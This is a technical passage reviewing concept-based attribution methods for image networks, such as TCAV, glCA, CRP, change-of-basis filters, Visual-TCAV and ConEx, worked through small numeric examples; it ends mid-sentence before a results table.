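With the fused vector, scores varied less across layers in all 27 cases that He and colleagues report for textures (nine pairs of concept and class in each of three convolutional networks). For "dotted" and "zebra" in GoogleNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. The fused vector was also harder to manipulate. When the researchers altered the "dotted" images so that their activations in one layer resembled those of "striped", that layer's ordinary score for "zebra" rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused vector's score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

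However, the training directly penalises variation in TCAV scores across layers, so the steadier scores are partly built in. A second penalty keeps each decoded vector close to a reconstruction of the layer's own vector. He and colleagues varied the balance between the two penalties for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogleNet:

| Vector | Weight on steady scores : weight on the layer's own vector | Mean TCAV score | Standard deviation across layers |
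|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | – | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| Fused | 3 : 1 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Fused | 1 : 1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| Fused | 1 : 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |

With equal weights, most of the improvement disappears, so fusion alone does little here to make the layers' scores agree. The scores are steady mainly because of the added pressure towards agreement. Without the second penalty, they collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, so they were steady across layers but uninformative.

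It is also unclear whether the decoded vector still describes the layer it is mapped back to. He and colleagues do not test whether this vector separates new images with the concept from images without it. To use a decoded vector for a concept-conditioned map, a tester would have to run that check in the chosen layer and compare the vector with the layer's own concept vector. If the layers encode different components of a concept, the differences between their vectors are information about the network that a fused vector would conceal.

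### Dependence on position

A vector with a separate weight for every activation can represent a concept in one part of the picture only. Nicolson and colleagues make this visible with spatial norms. For each grid cell p, they compute the length of the vector's weights there:

S_p = √(Σ_k v_kp²)

Cells with values near zero contribute almost nothing to the directional derivative. When the example images showed stripes only on the left, the large values were on the left too. When stripes could appear anywhere, each of the 30 refits had its own irregular pattern, but the average of their norms was nearly uniform. Averaging over refits can therefore hide that each vector depends on position.

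Such vectors can also show whether the network itself treats positions differently. For the class "striped triangles on the left", TCAV scores were high for "stripes on the left", but scores for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from random. Nicolson and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in a vision transformer, where spatial norms are not available, and describe that result as preliminary.

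CAVs averaged over the grid, like those in glCA, have no spatial norms to inspect, but the network may still treat positions differently. Suppose a channel's average activation rises by 2 when a surfboard is on the left and falls by 2 when it is on the right. With equal numbers of left and right images, the difference of means for that channel is zero, so the vector omits the channel even though the network may use it. Nicolson and colleagues did not test such vectors, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens. A simple check is to compare scores along the vector for new images with the concept on the left, in the centre and on the right.

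### A medical example

Nicolson and colleagues applied all three tests to a ResNet-50 they trained to recognise melanoma. They used 70 images per concept to fit vectors for clinical features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture or dark borders around it.

The clinical concept vectors were poor, even though the results looked convincing. Many TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect. But the vectors' accuracy was only 50% to 65% with random negatives and 60% to 75% with negatives in which the feature was absent, still below the 85% threshold in glCA. The vector for regular vessels also had zero or negative similarity with every other concept except irregular vessels, its supposed opposite.

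The researchers suspect that the shared negatives caused this similarity. Both vectors may largely represent visible vessels, since the negatives showed none. Using irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones, as in Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs, would address that problem more directly. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores, however well the layers agreed.

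Vectors for the shortcuts reached 80% to 90% accuracy but still had faults. The vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images improved its accuracy but barely changed this pattern. For rulers, one layer indicated a positive influence on the prediction of malignancy and another a negative one. The two layers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so the direction of the influence remained unclear.

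### Two scores from ConEx

Elisha and colleagues propose two numerical checks as part of ConEx, their method for combining concept maps with relevance. Vector-Concept Match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activations a of new image segments that show the concept:

VCM = average of cos(v, a)

For ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.68, against 0.49 to 0.56 for three earlier methods. A low score can mean that the vector has little in common with the concept's activations. But the formula uses only segments with the concept, so a high score may reflect something that all segments share, with or without the concept.

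Suppose that segments without the concept have the activations (10, 0) and segments with it have (10, 1). The concept's direction, (0, 1), scores only 0.10, while (1, 0) scores 0.995 despite containing no information about the concept. Subtracting the average score of segments without the concept would correct this, giving 0.10 for (0, 1) and about −0.005 for (1, 0). ConEx also builds its vectors from segments encoded in the same way as the test segments, which probably favours it in the comparison.

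Concept-Class Match instead compares the vector with the gradient of a class score:

CCM = average of cos(v, ∇h_k(a))

This is the directional derivative from TCAV divided by the lengths of both vectors. Unlike the TCAV score, it distinguishes strong from weak alignment. ConEx scored 28.0 for ResNet-50, against 20.2 to 23.0 for the other methods. These values appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. A cosine of 0.28 would be well above chance, since a random direction in a layer with 2,048 channels typically has a cosine of about ±0.02 with any given gradient.

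Concept-Class Match can show that a small step along the vector would barely change the class score, but not that the vector has the wrong label. The gradient itself, for example, would score a perfect 1 without representing any concept that a person could name. A low score does not necessarily mean that the vector is wrong, because an accurate surfboard vector should score near zero for "person" if the detector does not use surfboards to detect people. Selecting vectors with high scores would therefore bias the test towards finding that the detector uses the concept.

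## Filtering the backward pass by concept

Once a concept vector has passed its checks, the tester can use it to compute a map. In glCA, Motzkus and colleagues compute the map by choosing a starting output, propagating relevance back to the vector's layer, keeping only the part in the concept's direction, and propagating that part to the pixels.

The first two steps don't involve the concept, so a tester with ten concepts in one layer can do them once and repeat only the last two. Published methods differ mainly in the third step, the filter. In the small worked example below, the choice of filter changes the concept's share of the score from 62% to 101%.

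### Choosing the starting output

A classifier has one score per class, so it is usually obvious which output to start the backward pass from. A detector such as SSD or Faster R-CNN proposes many overlapping boxes and scores each one for every class. A single person may have dozens of boxes. To remove the duplicates, the software applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest box that is left.

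LRP has no rule for NMS because its rules divide a neuron's relevance among the inputs that add up to its activation, whereas NMS only keeps some boxes and drops others. Motzkus and colleagues therefore start the backward pass at the network's direct output, which still contains every proposal, and trace each final detection back to its entry there. The resulting map can explain the score of a box that survived NMS, but not why NMS dropped another box. For example, no choice of concept will show that a pedestrian is missing from the results because a neighbour's box suppressed theirs.

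The pass can start from three kinds of output:

- **The whole image.** The pass starts from all positive outputs at once, without NMS. Motzkus and colleagues set negative outputs to zero so that they cannot cancel positive evidence for the concept, and scale the rest to between 0 and 1 for numerical stability.
- **Selected objects.** A mask of ones and zeros picks out boxes, classes or both, for example every detected person.
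- **A single detection.** The mask keeps one box and one class.

To find out whether the surfboard raised the "person" score, the tester has to start the backward pass from that score alone. Both detectors learned from COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which "surfboard" is also a class. A whole-image pass would therefore start from the surfboard scores too, and the board would appear in the map even if it had no effect on the "person" score. Such a pass would also count duplicate boxes separately, which gives more weight to objects with many proposals. A whole-image pass is better suited to testing whether the detector uses a concept anywhere in the picture.

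Earlier methods offered less choice about where the backward pass starts. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection Through Concept-Specific Explanations* (Dreyer et al., 2022) explains one detection at a time, and another method from 2022 starts from all objects of one class. The mask in glCA allows either, but the pass always starts from class scores, not box coordinates. If a surfboard made the detector draw a person's box too wide, a glCA map would not show it.

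### Rules for the two parts of a detector

LRP needs a rule for every layer, and Motzkus and colleagues use different rules in the two main parts of the detector. In the heads, the final layers that turn features into boxes and scores, they use the epsilon rule:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / (z_j + ε_j)) · R_j

The ε-rule adds a small number ε_j, of the same sign as z_j, to the denominator of the basic rule. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has contributions of 1.1 and −1, which sum to z_j = 0.1. The basic rule would give its inputs relevances of 11 and −10. With ε_j = 0.1, they receive 5.5 and −5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. In practice, ε_j is usually much smaller and matters only where contributions almost cancel.

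In the backbone, the convolutional network that extracts the features, they use the alpha1-beta0 rule, which counts positive contributions only:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

Here z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a neuron with relevance 4 and contributions of 3, 2 and −1, the shares are 2.4, 1.6 and 0. They still sum to 4, but the input with the negative contribution receives no relevance. The rule never changes the sign of the relevance it passes down. If every layer below the concept's layer uses this rule, any negative value in the finished map must come from relevance that was already negative after filtering.

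In Faster R-CNN, the epsilon rule also covers the feature pyramid network, which combines backbone layers of different resolutions.

Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel. After training, the amounts are constants, so software can merge them into the weights of a neighbouring layer without changing any output. Merging does change the result of LRP, though, because LRP works layer by layer. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a channel, and batch normalisation multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 5. If batch normalisation is a separate layer, the sum contributes −2 to its output. The alpha1-beta0 rule ignores negative contributions, so neither input gets any relevance. After merging, the two inputs contribute −3 and 1, so the second gets some relevance. Motzkus and colleagues merge these layers in both detectors.

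*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses a network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in 12 types of zebrafish cell. The network's designers left out batch normalisation because they found that it distorted relevance. They also avoided max-pooling, and could then use the basic rule in every layer above the first. Few people testing a driving system could redesign its network to improve the explanations.

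### Masking whole channels

A network with three pixels and three channels is enough to compare the filters. Let every pixel have the value 1, and let

a₁ = 2x₁, a₂ = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂, a₃ = x₃

y = 0.2a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 0.1a₃

The activations are (2, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the channels' relevances are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). In the backward pass, channel 1 passes all its relevance to pixel 1. Channel 2 passes a quarter to pixel 1 and three quarters to pixel 2, and channel 3 passes everything to pixel 3. The ordinary attribution map is therefore (0.525, 0.375, 0.100).

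Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, has the simplest filter. It sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

where m_j is 1 for a chosen channel and 0 for any other. Keeping channel 1 alone passes on 0.40, all of it to pixel 1. The separate maps for channels 2 and 3 are (0.125, 0.375, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1), and the three maps add up to the ordinary one.

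In a convolutional layer, the mask covers a channel's entire grid. The tester can set masks in several layers at once, and choosing a class is equivalent to setting a mask at the output. Summing a map over all its pixels gives the channel's contribution to the score, and summing over a region gives that region's part of it. Achtibat and colleagues also followed relevance from a channel to the channels in the layer below. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, relevance passed from a channel for "animal on branch" to channels for horizontal wood, brown, knobby surfaces, and colourful feathers.

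CRP also made the map of the Northern Flicker easier to interpret. Separate maps for the most relevant channels let Achtibat and colleagues assign "red spot" and "black eyes" to the head and two "dots" channels to the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction. The "red spot" channel was also the second most relevant at the tail, where the bird has a red stripe.

Achtibat and colleagues had to supply these names themselves. To help, they collect the images in which a channel has the highest relevance for a class, which they call Relevance Maximization. The usual alternative is to collect the images that activate the channel most, but those may show a pattern the network does not use for that class. Either way, a person looks for what the images have in common, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their own labels as subjective.

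This order of work suits exploration better than testing, because a tester who starts with the concept "surfboard" may find no channel for it, or several channels that each respond to part of it.

### Filtering along a vector

For the filter in glCA, Motzkus and colleagues give the formula

R_CAV = R · v

and they describe it as a linear projection of the relevance in the direction of the concept. The vector has one weight per channel, so presumably the same weights apply at every cell of the grid. In the three-pixel network, let v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1.

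The formula is ambiguous. An ordinary dot product would give a single number, 0.62, but the lower part of the network needs a value for each channel. There are two obvious ways to get one:

- **Multiply each channel's relevance by its weight.** This gives (0.32, 0.30, 0), with a total of 0.62. The pixels receive (0.395, 0.225, 0).
- **Project the relevance onto the vector.** The dot product multiplied by v gives (0.496, 0.372, 0), with a total of 0.868. The pixels receive (0.589, 0.279, 0).

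The word "projection" favours the second reading, but the printed formula favours the first if the dot means channel-by-channel multiplication. The paper doesn't specify whether the vector has unit length, and it mentions no code release that would settle the question. Anyone who implements glCA therefore has to choose a reading and should report which one they used.

The two readings can lead to different conclusions about what the model used, because projection can give relevance to a channel that had none, while multiplication only scales the relevance already there. If the output did not depend on channel 2, the channel's relevance would be 0, but projection would still assign it 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192 because the vector has a weight there. Similarly, if a surfboard vector also has some weight on a channel for waves, but the detector uses only the board channel, projection would put relevance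 on the waves and multiplication would not.

Motzkus and colleagues describe CRP as the special case of glCA in which the vector has a 1 for the chosen channel and zeros elsewhere. This is correct when CRP keeps one channel. With v = (1, 0, 0), multiplication by the weights and projection onto the direction both give (0.4, 0, 0), the same as the CRP mask, so their description doesn't show which reading they mean. The readings differ when CRP keeps several channels. A mask for channels 1 and 2 gives (0.4, 0.5, 0), as does multiplication by the weights (1, 1, 0), but projection onto that direction gives (0.45, 0.45, 0).

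According to Motzkus and colleagues, the main advantage of glCA is that it covers any linearly encoded concept, including one spread over many channels. However, any fault in the concept vector also affects the map. A CRP mask needs no example images, so it has no fitting error.

### Changing the basis

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, take a third approach, which turns a direction into a unit that LRP can mask. They insert a virtual layer that converts the activations to new coordinates and back:

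h = Uᵀa, a′ = Uh

U is an orthogonal matrix, which means its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Converting back therefore restores the original activations exactly, and the network's output doesn't change. Between the two conversions, each concept has its own coordinates. LRP propagates the output's relevance to these coordinates, and the tester keeps only those for the chosen concept.

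For a concept with a single direction v, the first column of U is v. How the tester fills in the other columns makes no difference to the concept's own relevance, which is

R_v = (v · a)(v · c)

Here c_j is R_j / a_j for active channels and 0 for inactive ones. The first factor measures how strongly the activations point along the concept, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to that direction. These are LRP's two conditions for relevance, that the feature is present and that the network responds to it. If the rest of the network is linear, as in the example, the second factor equals the directional derivative in TCAV.

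In the example, v · a is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The vector c equals the output weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), so v · c is 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46. The concept's relevance is 2.2 × 0.46 = 1.012. The virtual layer then passes this relevance back to the channels in proportion to their contributions to v · a (1.6, 0.6 and 0), which gives (0.736, 0.276, 0). All other directions together receive −0.012.

| Filter | Relevance kept in channel i | Total | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
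|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | R_i | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.100 |
| CRP, channel 1 alone | R_i if i = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| glCA, multiplication | v_i R_i | 0.620 | 0.395 | 0.225 | 0 |
| glCA, projection | v_i (v · R) | 0.868 | 0.589 | 0.279 | 0 |
| Change of basis, concept | v_i a_i (v · c) | 1.012 | 0.805 | 0.207 | 0 |
| Change of basis, remainder | R_i − v_i a_i (v · c) | −0.012 | −0.280 | 0.168 | 0.100 |

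In this network, the concept's share measures how much the output would fall if the concept were removed, so it can exceed 100%. Taking the concept's part out of the activations leaves (2, 1, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.24, −0.32, 1), which lowers the output by exactly 1.012, to −0.012. Neither 0.62 nor 0.868 corresponds to such a change. In a real network the later layers are not linear, so the share matches the change in output only approximately at best. The altered activations may also be impossible; for example, a channel that replaces negative values with zero could never produce −0.32.

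The pixel values are less reliable than the total. If the output ignored channel 2, the change of basis would still give that channel 0.6 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.096, and most of this would fall on pixel 2, even though that pixel would then have no influence on the output. The remainder contains −0.096 for the same channel, so the two cancel in the ordinary map, but a tester who looks only at the concept's map would not see the cancellation. In the surfboard example, the waves could again appear in the concept's map even if the network had not used them. Of the three vector filters, only multiplication prevents this.

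All the vector filters also measure relevance relative to zero activation rather than to the activations of a typical image without the concept. Suppose such an image has the activations (1, 1, 1). Then v · a is 1.4, and the concept receives a relevance of 1.4 × 0.46 = 0.644 although it is absent. Of the 1.012 in the example, only 0.368 reflects the difference between the two images. A tester should therefore compute the concept's relevance for beaches without boards before interpreting the 1.012.

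### Finding relevant directions automatically

Chormai and colleagues developed the virtual layer mainly to discover concepts. Their first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), looks for the direction with the highest average relevance for a class:

maximise the average of (v · a)(v · c)

Uncentred principal component analysis (PCA) instead maximises the average of (v · a)², so it can select a direction in which the activations are large but which doesn't affect the output. PRCA can be solved directly, since v is the eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ with the largest eigenvalue.

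To test a direction, Chormai and colleagues removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from each image, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the class score fell. A lower value means a faster fall and so a better map. For one VGG16 network with LRP, the value was 5.36 with the PRCA direction, 7.67 with the most relevant single channel, 7.92 with PCA and 9.28 with a random direction. PRCA was the best of these four in all six combinations of network, data set and attribution method.

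This is evidence that one direction can capture more of what a network uses for a class than any one channel. It is weaker evidence about a vector for a concept the tester has chosen, since PRCA selects its direction for high relevance. Chormai and colleagues also observe that PRCA did better than the unfiltered map, at 5.97, and suggest that the filter removes inhibitory signals. However, PRCA did better in only two of the six combinations. The unfiltered map had the lower value in the other four, though in one of them the difference was well within the error.

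Their second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the activations into several groups of directions. It favours groups that have very high relevance in some images, and divisions in which no group has most of the relevance. For "basketball" in VGG16, four groups produced maps that highlighted the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. As with CRP, people supplied those names by looking at the maps.

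In a version of the patch test that removes patches from all four maps in parallel, DRSA scored 2.81 for the same VGG16 network, against 5.97 for a single map (lower is better). Four random groups scored 4.07, so more than half of the improvement came from simply dividing the map. A variant of DRSA that ignores the output's response scored 3.20, and comparing DRSA with this variant gives a better measure of what relevance adds to the search.

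Vectors for different named concepts are seldom perpendicular, which is a problem for a tester who uses several. In the three-pixel network, v has a relevance of 1.012 and the direction (1, 0, 0) has a relevance of 0.4. Their sum exceeds the output by 0.412 because they partly describe the same activations. Chormai and colleagues had to adapt the virtual layer to use Zhou and colleagues' labelled concept vectors, which don't form an orthogonal basis. The vectors for "surfboard" and "sea" may well be similar, so the tester can compute a separate map for each but shouldn't add their shares.

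### What happens to conservation

Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge that their filter breaks conservation between adjacent layers, but they consider this reasonable because the filter is meant to remove information that does not belong to the concept. Every filter in the table discards relevance for the same reason. A more informative test is whether the kept and discarded parts, computed in the same way, would add up to the score.

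With CRP they do, since every channel's relevance ends up in exactly one map. For a change of basis, Chormai and colleagues prove it in general:

Σ_k (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc) = a · c = Σ_j R_j

where U_k contains the columns of U for concept k. Under some further assumptions about the network and the attribution method, the maps also add up at every pixel. In the example, pixel 1 receives 0.805 from the concept and −0.280 from the remainder, which gives the 0.525 of the ordinary map. If the attribution method itself loses relevance, as the epsilon rule does, the virtual layer can't restore it.

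Multiplication fails this test. The direction v and two others, (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are mutually perpendicular and span the whole space. Multiplying the relevance by each direction gives totals of 0.62, 0.16 and 0.10, which sum to 0.88, so 0.12 of the relevance is not assigned to any concept. Projection gives totals of 0.868, 0.032 and 0.100, which sum to 1, but these are not the effects of removing each direction.

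A glCA map therefore shows where relevance lies along the concept, but its values are not portions of the score under either reading. To support a statement such as "the surfboard supplied 30% of the person score", a tester needs at least to make the change of basis and, in a non-linear network, also to run an experiment with the concept removed.

### Negative weights and the colours of the map

Motzkus and colleagues colour positive values red and negative values blue, and describe red pixels as supporting the selected class and blue pixels as not supporting it. This reading is right for an ordinary LRP map, but it can be wrong for a filtered map if the vector has negative weights, as most vectors do. A channel receives a negative weight if it tends to be less active when the concept is present, or if a classifier uses it to cancel a distractor.

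Suppose that the second weight is negative, so that v = (0.8, −0.6, 0), and everything else stays the same:

| Filter | Total | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.020 | 0.245 | −0.225 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.004 | 0.013 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Change of basis | −0.140 | −0.203 | 0.063 | 0 |

In the ordinary map, pixel 2 supports the output with 0.375, but multiplication turns it blue because its channel has a negative weight for the concept. Multiplication can also turn negative relevance positive. A channel with a relevance of −0.2 and a weight of −0.5 passes on +0.1, so something that lowered the "person" score would appear in red.

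The change of basis reverses both colours, and its negative total here reflects a concept that is present and works against the output. The activations have a component of 1.0 along v, and the output changes along v at a rate of 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, so removing the component would raise the output from 1 to 1.14. The totals for the two readings of glCA are positive and close to zero, which would suggest that the concept hardly mattered.

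Motzkus and colleagues report a practical effect of this kind. In some layers, Net2Vec vectors gave negative attribution to features outside the concept. Uninformative pixels, whose values were close to zero, then ranked above pixels that showed the object but not the concept.

A tester who uses multiplication can separate the two meanings by running the last step twice, first with only the positive weights and then with only the negative ones. The first map contains relevance from channels that indicate the concept, and its colours have their usual meaning. The second contains relevance from channels that indicate the concept's absence.

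### Concept usage

The map shows where the concept's relevance lies. Motzkus and colleagues measure how much there is by comparing the relevance in the layer with and without the filter, and they call this ratio the concept usage of a prediction. They give no exact formula, but the obvious choice is to divide the total relevance after the filter by the total before it. In the three-pixel network, where v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), this formula gives a concept usage of 62% with multiplication, 87% with projection and 101% with a change of basis.

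The vector's length also affects the result. An SVM's vector is longer when the margin between the two sets of images is narrower, so a concept that is hard to separate could appear to have higher usage. The map would look the same, because the software rescales it for display. The tester should therefore divide every vector by its length first.

Multiplying by a normalised vector can also give a concept low usage simply because it is spread over many channels. If a vector of length 1 has equal weights on all 512 channels, each weight is about 0.044, so the filter passes on only 4.4% of the relevance. A vector with a single weight of 1 passes on everything in that channel. With projection, the vector with equal weights passes on 100% of the relevance. Multiplication can still be used to rank images for the same vector and layer, but it is a poor basis for comparing concepts.

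Usage can also be misleading when positive and negative relevances cancel. If two channels have relevances of 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and a concept that covers only the first channel would have a usage of 3,000%. Using absolute values in both totals avoids this, but the result no longer shows whether the concept supported or opposed the output. A report should give the totals as well as the ratio.

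Motzkus and colleagues sorted images by their usage of "wheel" and found that images with similar values showed wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. They conclude that the vectors encoded particular views of a wheel rather than the concept as a whole.

The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because a large wheel seen from the side may also give the detector better evidence. The two factors of the change of basis, v · a and v · c, can help the tester tell whether the vector misses a wheel or the detector relied on it less. If v · a is much lower at an office-chair wheel than at bicycle wheels, the vector probably doesn't cover it. If v · a is similar but v · c is close to zero, the layer represents the wheel but the output doesn't respond to it. In a convolutional layer, the tester would compare the factors at the grid cells where the wheels are.

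### Starting from the concept instead of the class

The backward pass can also start in the middle of the network. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* distinguishes two kinds of map for a channel. A class-conditional map starts from a class output and keeps only what passes through the channel, as in CRP, so it shows which parts of the input contributed to the output through that channel. An activation-seeded map shows what the channel detected. It starts from the channel's own activation, so later layers can't affect it.

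The same choice exists for a concept vector. In the three-pixel network with v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a pass that starts from the concept's own activation, v · a = 2.2, gives the pixels (1.75, 0.45, 0). The change of basis gave (0.805, 0.207, 0), the same map multiplied by 0.46, the output's response to the concept. After rescaling for display, the two would look identical. If the output didn't respond to the concept, the class-conditional map would be all zeros, while the activation-seeded map would not change.

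In a convolutional layer, the response can differ from cell to cell, so the maps can differ in shape too. Suppose a picture contains two bicycles, and v · a is 2.2 at one wheel of each. The score for the first bicycle may have a response of 0.46 to the concept at its own wheel and 0 at the second bicycle's wheel. An activation-seeded map that starts from both cells would highlight both wheels, while the class-conditional map for the first bicycle would highlight only that bicycle's wheel.

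An activation-seeded map, like a concept map, is the same for every detection. Class-conditional maps for "person" and "surfboard" can be compared with each other, and the DNA researchers similarly use theirs to compare one channel's role across cell types.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* also includes a simulation in which the researchers knew exactly what the network used. Each of the network's 32 channels detected one short DNA pattern, and the output depended on only 16 of the channels. The other 16 had a relevance of zero, so their class-conditional maps would be empty. Activation-seeded maps for those channels would still clearly show their patterns whenever they occurred in the sequence.

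Relevance did not show whether the network was right to use a pattern. Eight of the 16 channels in use detected patterns that had no effect on the simulated quantity the network was supposed to predict. In one run, five of the eight channels with the highest relevance detected such patterns, and their maps were as clear as those of the other three. To tell them apart, the researchers needed a statistical test that compared the channels' relevance with the true values over many sequences.

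## Combining a concept map with an attribution map

A second family of methods leaves the backward pass unfiltered. These methods separately compute a concept map, which shows where a layer detects the concept, and an attribution map, which shows how much the layer's activations mattered for the class, then multiply the two. A location scores highly only if the layer detects the concept there and the output depends on those activations. Visual-TCAV and ConEx are the main examples.

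### Where the layer detects the concept

Visual-TCAV starts from a difference of means, which De Santis and colleagues average over the grid to get a pooled vector with one weight p_i per channel. The concept map is a weighted sum of the channels at every grid cell, with negative results replaced by zero:

M = max(0, Σ_i p_i · F_i)

Here F_i is the grid of activations in channel i. The map's raw values depend on the layer and on the length of the vector, so the method sets a scale from the example images. For each example, it computes the contraharmonic mean of the map, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean stays close to the high values even if the concept fills little of the picture. For example, a map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 has an ordinary mean of 1 but a contraharmonic mean of 4.

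The median over the images with the concept becomes the upper bound u, and the median over the images without it becomes the lower bound ℓ. The method clips values outside these bounds and rescales the rest:

M̂ = (M − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

With bounds of 2 and 6, a raw value of 7 becomes 1 and a raw value of 3 becomes 0.25.

A common alternative stretches each map from its own minimum to its own maximum, which makes something bright in almost every picture. De Santis and colleagues compared this method with using bounds from the examples, on a network trained on pictures with a pasted letter. In pictures without the letter, the stretched maps averaged 0.44 for "C" and 0.27 for "T", while the maps with bounds from the examples averaged 0.003 and 0.001. A tester who stretched each map could easily mistake a faint response on an empty beach for a detected surfboard.

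### Integrated Gradients

For the second factor, Visual-TCAV uses Integrated Gradients, a 2017 attribution method designed to handle features whose effect has levelled off, which plain gradients can miss. Suppose the output equals the activation a, capped at 1, and a is 2. The gradient is 0 because a small change in a has no effect, even though the output is 1 only because a is at least 1.

Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual activations a, and multiplies it by the distance covered:

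IG_i = (a_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_k(b + α(a − b))/∂a_i dα

where z_k is the score of class k before the software converts scores to probabilities. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This holds in general: the attributions sum to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, a property called completeness. It plays the same part as conservation in LRP.

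The original method attributes the score to pixels. De Santis and colleagues apply it to the activations of the chosen layer, with a baseline of all zeros. Replacing the zeros with the average activations of random images changed the final concept scores by less than 0.02 on average. However, all five concepts in that test were closely tied to their class, such as "striped" for zebras, so scores for concepts that merely appear alongside the object could be more sensitive to the baseline.

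Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at points along the path. De Santis and colleagues used 300 points, but 20 gave nearly identical scores. Using 20 points reduced the computing time for one concept and one class in the network InceptionV3, with 200 images and seven layers, from almost 24 minutes to about three and a half.

### The masked sum

Before combining the two factors, the method makes two adjustments. It drops negative attributions and rescales the others so that they sum to the class's rise in score over the baseline, divided by the largest such rise of any class. It also drops the negative weights in the pooled vector and divides the others by the largest. The concept's attribution is then

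A = Σ_cells M̂ · Σ_i p̂_i · ÎG_i

where the hats mark the adjusted values. Take a grid with two cells and a layer with two channels, whose weights for the concept are 1 and 0.5:

| Cell | Attribution, channel 1 | Attribution, channel 2 | Weighted sum | Concept map | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The concept's attribution is 0.5125 out of a total of 0.8. The total is below 1 because another class gained more over the baseline. Cell B has more than half as much weighted evidence as cell A but adds little to the result, because the layer barely detects the concept there.

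Such scores can explain mistakes. For example, when a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

Because the method drops negative attributions, the surfboard would get an attribution close to zero if it lowered the "person" score, the same as if it had no effect. The rescaling also hides cancellation. If two activations have attributions of 3 and −2, the score rises by 1, and the method assigns that whole rise to the first activation.

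### Why the scores do not add up

The scores of several concepts can add up to more than the total they are meant to explain. Suppose a second concept has channel weights of 0.8 and 1 and a concept map of 1 in both cells. It receives 0.42 from cell A and 0.26 from cell B, for a score of 0.68. Adding the first concept's score of 0.51 gives 1.19, which is more than the total of 0.8.

Both concepts draw on the same channels in the same places, and the formula doesn't divide the evidence between them. Scaling the largest weight to 1 makes this worse because every concept can then receive the full attribution of its strongest channel. De Santis and colleagues give the example of "car" and "wheel", since a wheel is part of a car. They warn against reading the scores as parts of the prediction, and point out that the method can't show whether a list of concepts is complete. A sum below the total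 is no more informative, since it may still count some evidence twice and miss the rest.

### ConEx

Visual-TCAV requires the tester to collect images for every concept. ConEx, which Elisha and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automates this step:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visible attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" and "thick tail" for golden retrievers.
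2. Grounded SAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in the images of that class. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of them and pass a 20% threshold for how well they cover the object.
3. The network encodes 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. The difference of means gives the vector.
4. For a new image, ConEx computes a concept map and multiplies it by LRP relevance.
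5. It adds up the maps of all the concepts for the class, with more weight on concepts whose removal lowers the class probability.

In the third step, ConEx runs the image through the network together with the segment's outline and, at each layer, keeps only the activations from inside the outline. If it blacked out everything around a dog's ear instead, the network would respond to the artificial edge as well as the ear. In the first layer, ConEx also fills a narrow border with the average colour of nearby pixels in the segment.

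The product in the fourth step has nearly the same form as in Visual-TCAV:

C = M̂ · Σ_i max(0, w_i) · R_i

where w_i is the concept's weight for channel i and R_i is the channel's relevance. For the fifth step, ConEx blacks out the region where the concept map is above its average. If the class probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept's weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

To measure faithfulness, Elisha and colleagues used insertion and deletion tests. An insertion test reveals an image's pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and records how quickly the class probability rises. A deletion test removes them in the same order and records how quickly it falls. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the results were:

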